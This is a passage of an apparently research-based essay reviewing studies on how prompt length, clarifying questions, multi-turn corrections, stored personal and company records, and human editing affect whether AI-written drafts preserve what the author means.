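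Richter and Papadakis also simulated the questions. GPT-4.1 mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed, and a second model that knew the intended program answered. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and eventually to 51.3%. The share was 75.8% with the original descriptions. The share of tasks on which all the programs agreed and were wrong grew from 23.0% to 48.7%, partly because the questions covered only points on which the programs differed. If two programs shared a serious mistake and differed on a minor detail, the question would be about the detail. Similarly, if five drafts of Ruth's email all offered to revisit the plan but had different greetings, the software would ask her about the greeting.

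### What questions add and what they cost

Questions can help a lot in writing tasks if they draw out information that the prompt omits. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used writing tasks that professionals in fields such as law and medicine had described in detail. They gave the model the goal and the facts but hid the recommended procedure and the required format and contents. The model could ask a simulated user who knew the hidden parts up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the text, and another model checked it against a list of the requirements. The table shows the average share of requirements met.

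| Subject | No questions | GPT-4o asks | Specially trained small model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 46% | 56% | 83% |
| Technology | 41% | 50% | 53% |
| Humanities | 40% | 57% | 71% |

Huang and colleagues trained the small model by rewarding it for every question whose answer drew on the hidden information. It asked better questions than GPT-4o, although it is a much weaker model overall. They argue that untrained models tend to ask about what is already in the prompt rather than what is missing. Even so, almost half the requirements in technology remained unmet after five good questions.

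The simulated user makes these gains look somewhat easier to get than they are. It could answer every question from a written specification, however many there were. Real authors get tired of answering, and often can't answer a question until they have seen a draft.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied real people and found a less obvious drawback. They gave 180 participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three fixed requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers, and then followed the answers. For the other half, it chose at random. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements. For example, one proposed a two-week installation when the limit was one week.

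| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The participants who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, since their recommendations suited them better and needed fewer changes. But they also accepted more of the faulty ones, and participants described the error in 23% of cases when it concerned a subject they had been asked about, compared with 37% when it didn't. If a model asked Ruth how warm the email should be and then got the warmth right, she might be less likely to notice a promise in the same paragraph.

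The time saved is also smaller than it looks, because the reading times leave out the time participants spent answering the questions.

### Corrections spread over several turns

Models do worse when information arrives in pieces than when it is all in one prompt. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into short pieces. One arithmetic problem became a question about how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages giving how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once.

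Models given the same pieces in a single list kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. When the pieces came separately, the models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers after the missing facts arrived. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

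Newer models still show this loss, and only some of them lose less. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the six kinds of task with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) used a different task, answering questions that require several facts. They found an average loss of 17% across ten models, or 11.7% when the models could also retrieve documents.

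In these simulations, the user kept adding facts but never pointed out a mistake, whereas Ruth would tell the model to delete the offer. An explicit correction is probably harder to ignore. But Laban and Hayashi think their figures understate the problem in real use, because their simulated users stayed on the subject and eventually supplied everything the model needed.

Restating everything at the end recovers some of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete instruction, 59.1 with the pieces, and 76.6 when a final message repeated all the pieces. The rest of the loss may come partly from the model's own earlier replies, which remain in its input. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes cases in which a detail the model invented early on carried through several turns into a wrong final answer.

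Li and colleagues tested this by replacing all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write its last answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, because the replacement corrected 51% of the wrong answers but spoiled 15% of the right ones. It helped most when the model had to write commands for other software and did the most harm in programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code worth keeping.

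A draft email also contains choices worth keeping. Suppose the author in the thirty-choice example starts a new conversation with the original prompt and the six corrections. The new prompt doesn't specify the 24 choices that came out right. If the model's defaults are stable, they will come out right again. If the model makes each choice anew with an 80% chance of getting it right, about five of them will now be wrong. It is safer to paste the draft into the new conversation along with the corrections, or to edit it by hand.

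### Errors that survive a reading

Even experts often miss errors in AI drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical information service Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not address the errors adequately. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

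In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants who had not answered any questions described the error in 38% of the faulty recommendations, even though the requirements were on the screen beside the text. If the author in the thirty-choice example noticed errors at that rate, about one corrected draft in 50 would be completely right. Authors may well do better with their own emails, since they care about the result and know their requirements, but Ruth has no list to check her draft against unless she writes one.

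Polished prose seems to discourage editing. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers revised abstracts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On average, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written ones. Those abstracts may have needed less work, or their fluency may have hidden their flaws.

The wording of an AI draft also influences how people correct it. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners wrote spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers, both from scratch and by editing AI drafts. Some drafts came from a simple request to describe the scene, and others from a prompt that included professional guidelines and the video's context. The fuller prompt produced better drafts, which saved the editors time and effort, while the poorer drafts led to more deletion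 and rewriting. With both kinds of draft, the editors sometimes worked around the existing wording and left subtle inaccuracies. A fuller prompt was therefore useful even when a person was going to correct the draft.

Correcting a draft can take longer than writing from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than they would need to write their own. This is most likely for short messages, because the author saves little typing but still has to read the draft.

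### Drafts that change what the author means

An author may also accept a draft because they now prefer it to what they would have written. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals. Each participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

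Participants changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. Other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, then rated both paragraphs. They rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI-assisted version.

More input reduced the difference, but not in proportion to its length. Averaged over 20 scales, the two versions differed by 10.5 points when the model had seen only the numerical rating, 10.2 when it had seen the list of reasons, and 4.8 to 6.0 when it had seen the whole paragraph. The list is the closest of the three to an ordinary prompt, yet it preserved how the writer came across hardly better than the rating did. In a follow-up, a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the added extremity. Warning writers about such effects didn't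 lead them to edit more.

The AI-assisted paragraphs were not necessarily less accurate. Participants preferred them to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said that the AI version reflected their opinion better. Someone who writes hesitantly may hold a firm view, and a model could bring it out. But participants also said, on average, that they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. The study measured how differently readers perceived the two paragraphs, so it can't show which was closer to what the writer believed.

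*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that suggestions can change the belief itself. In the study, 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some of them with an assistant that offered to complete their sentences in favour of one side. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing in schools (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In a survey afterwards, the views of those who had used the assistant were closer to its position, although most of them had not noticed its bias.

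According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the AI's suggestions changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did, and warnings before or after writing did not prevent the shift. Some participants may have been persuaded by a good argument, which is not a failure, but the difference suggests that taking part in writing the text also had an effect. The researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided, so the experiments show that such an effect is possible but don't measure how large it is with an ordinary assistant.

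In interviews reported in *Reactive Writers* (2026), most participants felt in control of what they wrote, though the AI assistant's suggestions may have steered which ideas they took up. Three found the assistant a constant intrusion. One of them, a trained writer, complained that the suggestions "almost never were taking my writing where I wanted to go". A writer who already knows where the text should go can compare each suggestion with that plan.

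If Ruth read the stock refusal and decided that offering another look next quarter was only polite, she would correct nothing. A researcher who then asked her whether the email said what she meant would record a success. To detect that her intentions had changed, the researcher would have to record them before she saw the draft. Even writing them down herself might not lead her to correct it. The participants in Röttger and colleagues' study had just written out their opinions in full and still left most of the model's paragraphs as they were.

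## Studies of stored personal and organisational context

If the software doesn't keep a record of Ruth's correction when she deletes the offer to reconsider from today's email, she may have to delete it again tomorrow. With stored context, the author still has to supply the information, but can supply it once and use it many times. An assistant who has worked for Ruth for ten years needs fewer instructions than a temp who started this morning, because the assistant received most of them years ago. This is the strongest version of the case for short prompts, since it doesn't assume that a model can use information nobody has given it.

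The saving depends on how much of the text consists of standing information, which is roughly whatever will still hold for the author's next text. Ruth's usual sign-off and her long friendship with Daniel qualify, but her decision to promise him nothing about the surveys does not. Once she has sent the refusal, though, it is on file, and a model can use it to draft next month's note to Daniel's manager. She could also turn a one-off choice into a standing rule, such as "never promise anyone money in an email", so that she no longer has to state it.

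### The thirty choices with records

In the earlier example, a 400-word text involved 30 independent choices. Each took ten words to state, and the model's default for each was right 80% of the time. Suppose the model can use Ruth's records to make 20 of these choices, and gets each one right 98% of the time. She then states only the other ten, which takes 100 words instead of 300 for all 30. The chance that the whole text is right is 0.98 to the power 20, or 67%. Without the records, the same 100-word prompt would succeed only 1.2% of the time.

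The figure of 98% matters a great deal, because even a small error rate adds up over 20 choices:

| Chance of getting each recorded choice right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80%, the same as the defaults | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that uses the records correctly 90% of the time would produce an entirely correct text only about one time in eight. If it used them correctly less than 80% of the time, Ruth would be better off without them.

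The more choices the stored records cover, the fewer words the prompt's writer has to type. She types 50 words if they cover 25 choices and 200 if they cover ten. A weekly status report might be close to the first case. For a personal essay with a new argument, her records might settle hardly any of the choices.

The calculation also assumes that Ruth knows which ten choices to state. If she doesn't, she still needs 300 words to be certain the prompt is right. Knowing which ten to state may be harder than before, because she has to predict what the software will find in her files as well as what the model does by default.

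Reading and correcting a draft largely solves that problem. If Ruth gives no instructions about the 30 choices, the draft will contain 2.4 wrong ones on average, compared with six without records. She can correct them in about 24 words instead of 60. If she notices each wrong choice 90% of the time, the final text will be entirely right 79% of the time, compared with 55% without records.

Errors in records, like wrong defaults, tend to cause several mistakes at once. One wrong note about how well Ruth knows Daniel could spoil the greeting, the tone and the sign-off.

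### How records reach the model

Software can give a model an author's records in several ways, and each of them loses something.

| Method | How it works | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Software searches the records for passages that resemble the request and adds the best matches to the input | Relevant passages that use different words or just miss the cut |
| Summaries kept as memory | A model condenses past conversations into notes | Dates, qualifications and the reasons for a remark |
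| A written guide | The author writes down rules for reuse | Habits the author can't describe and cases nobody foresaw |
| Further training | A developer adjusts the model's parameters on the author's texts | The link between a fact and its source, and everything written since |

Retrieval depends heavily on how the software judges relevance. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) gave competing memory systems the same collection of facts about a person and compared the ten facts each chose for a given question. In 35.9% of the comparisons, two systems had no fact in common, and the average overlap was 8.3%. Some of the facts may have been nearly equivalent, but Ruth could easily get a different email from the same files if her company changed software supplier.

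A model can also read all the records at once, if they fit into its input. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compared this with two memory systems on standard tests of long conversations. On a test whose conversations fitted into the input, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 90% of questions correctly from the full text and 72% to 75% with the memory systems. On a test with much longer conversations, it answered 38% correctly without a memory system and 72% to 83% with one. Selecting and condensing records therefore loses information, but with a long enough history it loses less than working without a memory system.

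A written guide is the most deliberate kind of record. Gwern, who proposed that models interview authors, has written a *Manual of Style* for Gwern.net, mainly for "third-parties like LLMs". It is about 20,000 words long and has a condensed version. Some of its rules would be very hard to guess, such as using more formal prose for weirder topics. Others cover spelling, words for probabilities, and which details belong in a footnote. Gwern wants it to eventually be complete enough for a model that has never read anything on the site.

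If a guide of that length saved 200 words of prompt per text, it would take 100 texts to save as much typing as the guide required. The saving could be larger for the site's essays, which can run to 10,000 words, and the guide is also useful to human editors. But it contains only standing information, so even if a model followed every rule, the writer would still have to tell it what the next essay should argue. Models also follow a smaller share of their instructions when given more of them, which is a good reason to have the condensed version.

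A note about an unusual preference is much more useful than one about a common preference. Gwern's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* advises people who want future models to learn from their writing to record their values and preferences, particularly surprising ones. The same advice applies to a private file. A note that Ruth likes her emails to be clear gives the model almost no information. But if 95% of people thank a colleague when refusing a proposal, a note that Ruth never does gives the model 4.3 bits each time it applies.

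### Predicting people from their records

Gulaya's main experiment tested whether records can reveal how a person thinks. It used the autobiographies of 14 historical figures, including Saint Augustine and Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The first half of each autobiography served as the records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the person had responded to situations described in the second half. A panel of five models scored its predictions from 1 to 5 against the person's own account.

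The model knew nine of the 14 people very poorly from its training. For those nine, the records raised the average score considerably:

| What the model received | Gain over no records, in points |
|---|---|
| A description of how the person reasons, about 7,000 tokens long | 0.68 |
| A list of facts about the person, plus the description | 0.89 |
| The whole first half of the autobiography | 0.91 |

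The description averaged about 4% of the length of the half-autobiography but kept three-quarters of its benefit. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to put an author's standing information into a short file.

However, some of the 0.89-point gain probably reflects a greater willingness to guess. Refusing to answer usually scored 1 and a wrong prediction about the right person scored 2, so a model could gain a full point by guessing wrongly instead of refusing. The model hedged in 41.2% of its responses without records and in 0.4% with the facts and the description. The nine people also started from averages of 2 or less, so their average with the facts and description was below 2.9. A score of 3 meant that the prediction was in the right area but had the wrong outcome. Half an autobiography, which is more than most people have on file about how they think, therefore did not let the model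 reliably predict what its author would do.

Part of the gain may not have depended on knowing the particular person. Across the study, a description of the right person raised scores by 0.35 points, while a description of another subject chosen at random raised them by 0.15. Deliberately mismatched descriptions lowered them by 0.25. On questions that only required recalling a fact, even the right description could make the answer worse, because it led the model towards interpretation. Gulaya also develops the software that produced the descriptions, and no human readers scored the predictions.

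A person's history can also help a model guess what they want at a particular moment. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with passages that readers had highlighted in articles, lines from scripted dialogues, and posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. The model had to choose the intention behind each item from a list of 12, 30 or seven options. For example, somebody who highlights a technical term might want its definition or its history. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for a large general model, Gemini-3-flash, and for a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task.

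| Model and use of history | Highlights | Dialogue | Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, never | 32.4 | 41.4 | 46.3 |
| Gemini, always | 40.2 | 46.1 | 67.7 |
| Trained model, never | 48.7 | 67.3 | 75.5 |
| Trained model, always | 45.4 | 66.9 | 77.2 |
| Trained model, when it chose to | 51.5 | 69.7 | 79.6 |

History helped Gemini a lot, especially with the Weibo posts. But each stored item was labelled with the correct intention, so Gemini may have learned from the history how the researchers used their labels, as well as what the person tended to want. The trained model had already learned the labels, and history added only two to four points to its score. Even that gain depended on letting the model choose when to consult the history, which it did for 12% of the highlights, 20% of the dialogue lines and 45% of the posts. On two of the three collections, the model did worse when it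 was forced to consult the history every time than when it never did.

In some of the errors, an old record misled the model. One character's earlier lines were full of denials, so the model read "Just do nothing" as opposition when the character meant it as advice. In another case, a reader wanted the definition of a term, but the model inferred from a similar earlier highlight that the reader wanted its history.

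These judgements are also much coarser than an author needs. Choosing correctly among 12 intentions supplies at most 3.6 bits of information. Identifying Ruth's intention to refuse, for example, would not establish whether she wants to give a reason. Liu and colleagues did not test whether better guesses about intention led to better texts.

### Matching an author's style

Further training can teach a model to imitate an author's style very well. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), expert writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Readers, including experts with graduate training in creative writing, compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them.

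When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. They picked the AI passage as closer to the author's style in about 29% of pairs (odds ratio 0.16). After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors, that share rose to about 74% (odds ratio 8.16). The experts also preferred the trained model's passages for overall quality, though by a smaller margin.

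The median cost was $81 per author, and imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more text available. The comparison used models from 2024, so current models may do better from instructions and examples alone. It is still strong evidence that an author's past texts contain stylistic information that is hard to put into a prompt, as one would expect if much of an author's style is tacit.

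However, the writers and the models all received a detailed description of what the passage should contain, so the training supplied only the style. The readers judged whether a passage sounded like Han Kang and whether it was well written, not whether it expressed something Han Kang wanted to say.

A model trained on ten years of Ruth's emails might write "I can't make this work", as she would, and then offer in her voice to look at the plan again next quarter. This could be worse than a stock refusal, because Daniel might dismiss a standard phrase as politeness but would probably believe a promise that sounded like Ruth.

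*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that many of the expert writers drew a similar distinction when they learned that they had preferred AI text. They said the value of writing lies in the process and the intention rather than in the quality of the result. They had an obvious motive for saying so, but a model can match a writer's voice without knowing the writer's purpose.

### Whether people prefer answers that use their records

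In most of these experiments, somebody other than the prompt's author decided what counted as a good result. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had 87 people judge answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Each person compared two answers from the same model. For one answer, the model had received nine notes from a profile of that person, drawn from earlier conversations and recent events. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the notes.

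| Instruction | Preferred the answer with notes | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use them only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The notes made no clear difference overall, and pushing the model to use them made the answers less popular. Results differed greatly between models. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answer with notes more often than not for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer without notes by almost two to one. The notes came from the same kind of profile for every model, so how a model uses records seems to matter as much as having them.

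The researchers selected the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the notes had changed the answer most, so these figures do not show how often records help in ordinary use. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Such inconsistency would make any real benefit look smaller than it is.

People tended to dislike answers that assumed more about them than the question justified. *OP-Bench* (2026) traces this kind of error to two causes that reinforce each other. Memory software retrieves notes even when none is relevant, and models then give those notes too much weight. Short notes can also make a passing remark look like a personality trait, a risk that *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes to sparse and fragmented memories. If Ruth once complained about a long report, a note that she "prefers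 brevity" might later lead a model to draft a curt letter of condolence for her.

Automatic judges chose the answers with notes more often than people did. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with notes 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and a model built to predict human preferences chose it 81% of the time. Studies that let a model decide whether personal context improved an answer may therefore overstate the value of that context. Gulaya's panel had the person's own words to compare with, which should have reduced this bias.

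People can also notice that a model is personalised without finding it more helpful. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about their relationships every day for five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. The first two groups rated their models as much more personalised than the third group did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but not as more useful, competent or appropriate. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days at similar rates in all three groups.

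One reason may be that each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes, so people without stored context had time to explain their situation. Stored context should matter more when the author types one line and expects a finished text. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge such tools by whether they feel personal. An email to Daniel that mentioned his children, his holiday and his last three projects would feel very personal but could still misstate Ruth's answer.

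Participants in both personalised groups were also less inclined to follow the model's advice after the first session, when the model in one of those groups had no earlier conversations to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. If so, telling a model to sound as if it knows users can make them less inclined to follow its advice, even when it has no information about them.

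### Watching the author at work

Past texts can't contain a decision that Ruth made ten minutes ago, but her screen might show signs of it. If software recorded her opening the budget memo, rereading Daniel's proposal and then starting a reply, it would have some information about that particular reply before she typed a prompt. Continuous observation could therefore extend the case for stored context to information that ordinary records miss.

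Shao and colleagues built an assistant that watches the screen, keeps notes and offers help when it judges that the user would welcome it. Ten people used it for a week. The researchers measured its timing with an F1 score, which combines the share of its offers that were welcome with the share of occasions for help that it detected. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. Six of the ten participants received no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six received some later.

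Over one researcher's own week with the assistant, its rules for when to help became more precise. By the second day, it treated the word "TODO" on the screen as a sign that help was welcome. By the fifth, it helped when the researcher was filling in a TODO but not when the researcher was only scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it distinguished writing new material from inserting material that the researcher had already checked and preferred to handle personally.

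A profile written in advance might well have missed these distinctions. In a larger test with simulated users, Shao and colleagues compared learning from feedback with giving the model the exact description the simulation used. With the smallest of the three models tested, learning from feedback gave an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the description. This is some evidence that feedback can teach a model things that even an accurate description doesn't convey, though a model played the users.

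The week-long study had no comparison group, and it counted a missed opportunity only when someone asked for help directly. It also measured when to offer help, which is a simpler question than what to write. Software might correctly infer from Ruth's screen that she is about to answer Daniel and still not know what she has decided. The budget memo could have persuaded her to refuse, or to merge the surveys while there was still money.

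### What company records contain

An organisation's files contain facts that no individual author has written down, which should make short prompts safer at work. But those facts are hard to find and interpret. *ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) presents a test of 2,341 documents and 907 questions, made from a real company's records with the names and dates changed. Some answers are in a single document, some require combining several, and others depend on a relationship that no document states.

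For example, one report might mention that an engineer worked on a module, while other documents show that the module belongs to a larger project. People at the company would say the engineer worked on the project, even though no document states this. The table gives average accuracy across eight models, using the best search method for each kind of question.

| Where the answer is | Model searches the records | Model receives the right documents |
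|---|---|---|
| In one document | 63.2% | 87.4% |
| Spread over several documents | 52.5% | 93.8% |
| Not stated in any document | 36.2% | 69.6% |

When the documents stated a fact, most of the difficulty was in finding it. When a relationship was unstated, models still failed about three times in ten, even with the right documents. Some of those failures reflect missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning, since the answers depended on company conventions that the models were not given.

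These results suggest that the assumed 98% reliability is optimistic. Suppose the model finds and uses the right record for 63.2% of the 20 recorded choices and otherwise falls back on a default that is right 80% of the time. Each choice is then right 93% of the time, and all 20 are right only 22% of the time. If the model always had the right documents and used 87.4% of the records correctly, all 20 would be right 60% of the time. These figures may be too low for an ordinary email, because Ruth's usual tone is probably easier to find than an obscure project assignment. They could also be too high, because a model that finds the wrong document may do worse than its default.

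Other tests of company assistants are less informative about writing. *DRBench* (2025) has 100 tasks that combine the web with a company's emails, chats and files, such as working out how to change a product plan to comply with a standard. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) contains 500,000 artificial documents from nine kinds of source. It leaves several kinds of question for future work, including finding the latest document on a subject and describing employees' responsibilities and relationships. Ruth's email involves both, since the model would have to know which version of the budget is current and that she and Daniel are old friends.

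All of these tests use questions whose answers somebody could establish, but company records often lack answers to the questions that matter most to an author. As Zheng, Wu and Liu point out, people produce most documents in the course of their work, not to explain it to a future reader. Minutes may record that a committee rejected a merger without mentioning that the chair distrusts the person who proposed it. A decision made in a corridor may never be written down, and if it is, the reasons may not be. A model could learn from a note reading "surveys to stay separate" what to write to Daniel, but not whether the subject is closed or just awkward this year.

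Access rules further limit which records the model can use. An assistant should be able to open only what its user may open. If only the finance department can read the budget memo and Ruth heard about the cut in conversation, the model can't find the reason for her refusal. If Ruth can open the memo but Daniel can't, checking her permissions won't stop the model from leaking the reason in the email to him.

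Privacy also limits what personal records contain. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* told participants to leave sensitive information out of their profiles, and Shao and colleagues kept the screen observations on each person's own computer. Both precautions are reasonable, but a sensitive fact may determine what a text must not imply, so an author who keeps it out of the records may have to put a short warning in the prompt.

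### Records that are out of date

A stored record can become outdated before a model uses it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect when a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. If the user then asks an assistant to plan the week's commute, a search for records about commuting may find the remark about cycling and miss the one about the injury.

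The test has 400 such cases, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For each case, Chao and colleagues asked each model directly whether the old fact still held, then made a request that wrongly assumed it did, then made an ordinary request that depended on the new situation. The best model responded correctly to 55.2% of these prompts.

Real records are probably easier on average, because Chao and colleagues had a model write remarks that would be hard to connect with the old fact. Some of the intended answers are also debatable. In one case, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The tested model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could have been on holiday. The test also doesn't measure how often records go out of date, since every case contains an outdated fact by design.

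Updating the record may not be enough either. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) examines plans and recommendations that still rest on an old fact after the memory contains the new one. Checking each statement in a draft can miss this problem, because the draft may depend on an unstated assumption. For example, a plan for the user to leave home at 8:40 might assume they will cycle, without mentioning a bicycle.

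Emails have the same problem. Suppose Ruth turned down several of Daniel's earlier ideas but always offered to reconsider them the next quarter, because her budget usually grew in those years. A model could infer that Ruth likes to keep rejected ideas open for later. Her behaviour alone can't show whether she had a lasting preference or was responding to her budget. Adding more of these old emails would make the model more confident of the wrong conclusion.

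A note giving the reason would help, such as "offered to revisit because we expected more money in spring". People rarely write such notes, since the reason is obvious to them at the time. Ruth can still override the pattern by typing "promise nothing", but she has to realise that her own past emails make the unwanted promise more likely.

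## What writers supply in practice and whether their meaning survives

In most of the experiments described so far, a model produces a text from instructions and records. Many people who use a model for writing instead paste in a text they have already written and ask for changes. The model then has the author's full text, so if the meaning changes, the cause must be something other than a short prompt.

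### What people ask for

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT messages up to July 2025. Writing accounted for 28.1% of all messages and about 40% of work-related ones. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify their text, and in the other third they asked for new text. Requests to edit or critique a text made up 10.6% of all messages and translation another 4.5%, compared with 8% for personal writing such as emails and 1.4% for fiction. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* concludes that people use ChatGPT more as an editor, translator and critic than as an author.

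David Deming, one of the economists behind the study, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) the example of cutting 1,000 words down to 800, where the prompt is longer than the output. Most writing requests are therefore no evidence for or against short prompts. The author has already done what the argument for long prompts says is necessary, but someone who wants a letter translated has to supply the letter, whatever they think of a model's ability to guess. The dispute about prompt length concerns the remaining third of writing requests, or about 9% of all ChatGPT messages.

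The two-thirds may include some texts that the user did not write. The software classified one message at a time, with up to ten earlier messages as context, so it may have counted "make it warmer" as a request to modify text even if ChatGPT had written the draft. Students do make such requests. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025), 20 participants asked for an entire essay, the most common kind of request. Participants often then gave some feedback and asked for a rewrite. One told ChatGPT to replace self-driving cars with an example that people use every day.

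What writers ask for also depends on the task. When participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) wrote short stories, 38% of their requests were for edits, 30% for drafts, and 14% for opinions or help with the story. In a second experiment, whose format left less room for rephrasing, participants rarely asked for edits.

More recent OpenAI figures suggest that people at work mostly want a finished product. *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something at work as elsewhere. It still lists writing among the leading uses, but gives no new split between editing and drafting. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes company subscriptions, so it probably underrepresents business use.

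### Short messages and the reasons behind them

Ordinary messages to chatbots are very short. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,155 conversations between 1,058 people and 20 models. The median user message was 13 tokens long, about the length of Ruth's one-line request, while the replies ran to about 561 tokens.

That ratio covers every subject, and travel, food and daily life were among the most common. People asking for a recipe have no text of their own to paste in, so the figure does not show how long prompts for emails or essays are. A median also does not show how much text is supplied by the minority who paste in a whole draft. A typical conversation had eight turns, counting both sides, so the user supplied perhaps four short messages.

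Logs normally record what people typed but not what they meant. Jin and colleagues therefore asked participants to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply, which produced 10,174 notes. One participant asked for help preparing for a trip. The message read like any other travel question, but the note showed that the participant was anxious and had little experience of going abroad. The model replied with a standard checklist, which the participant noted was generic because it overlooked the conference they were going to. Their next message only asked for a structured breakdown.

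Leading models struggled to infer such thoughts from the conversation. When a model could read the notes, its predictions of the user's behaviour improved by 41.7%. So the notes contained useful information that the messages lacked, which broadly fits the argument for long prompts.

The traveller's case also shows why logs probably understate how often models guess wrong. Jin and colleagues classified 57% of user messages as extending or building on the previous task and only 2.9% as second attempts or revisions, and they infer that people rarely need to rephrase a request. But the traveller's follow-up looks like an ordinary extension of the task, and only the private note shows that the first answer wasn't what the traveller meant.

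### Sentences that become more certain

The simplest way to test whether a model preserves meaning is to ask it to paraphrase a complete sentence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the paraphrase or the original expressed more certainty.

Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the scientific paraphrases differed from the original in certainty, as did 24% to 38% of the radiology paraphrases. Most models raised the certainty of claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding on an X-ray, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

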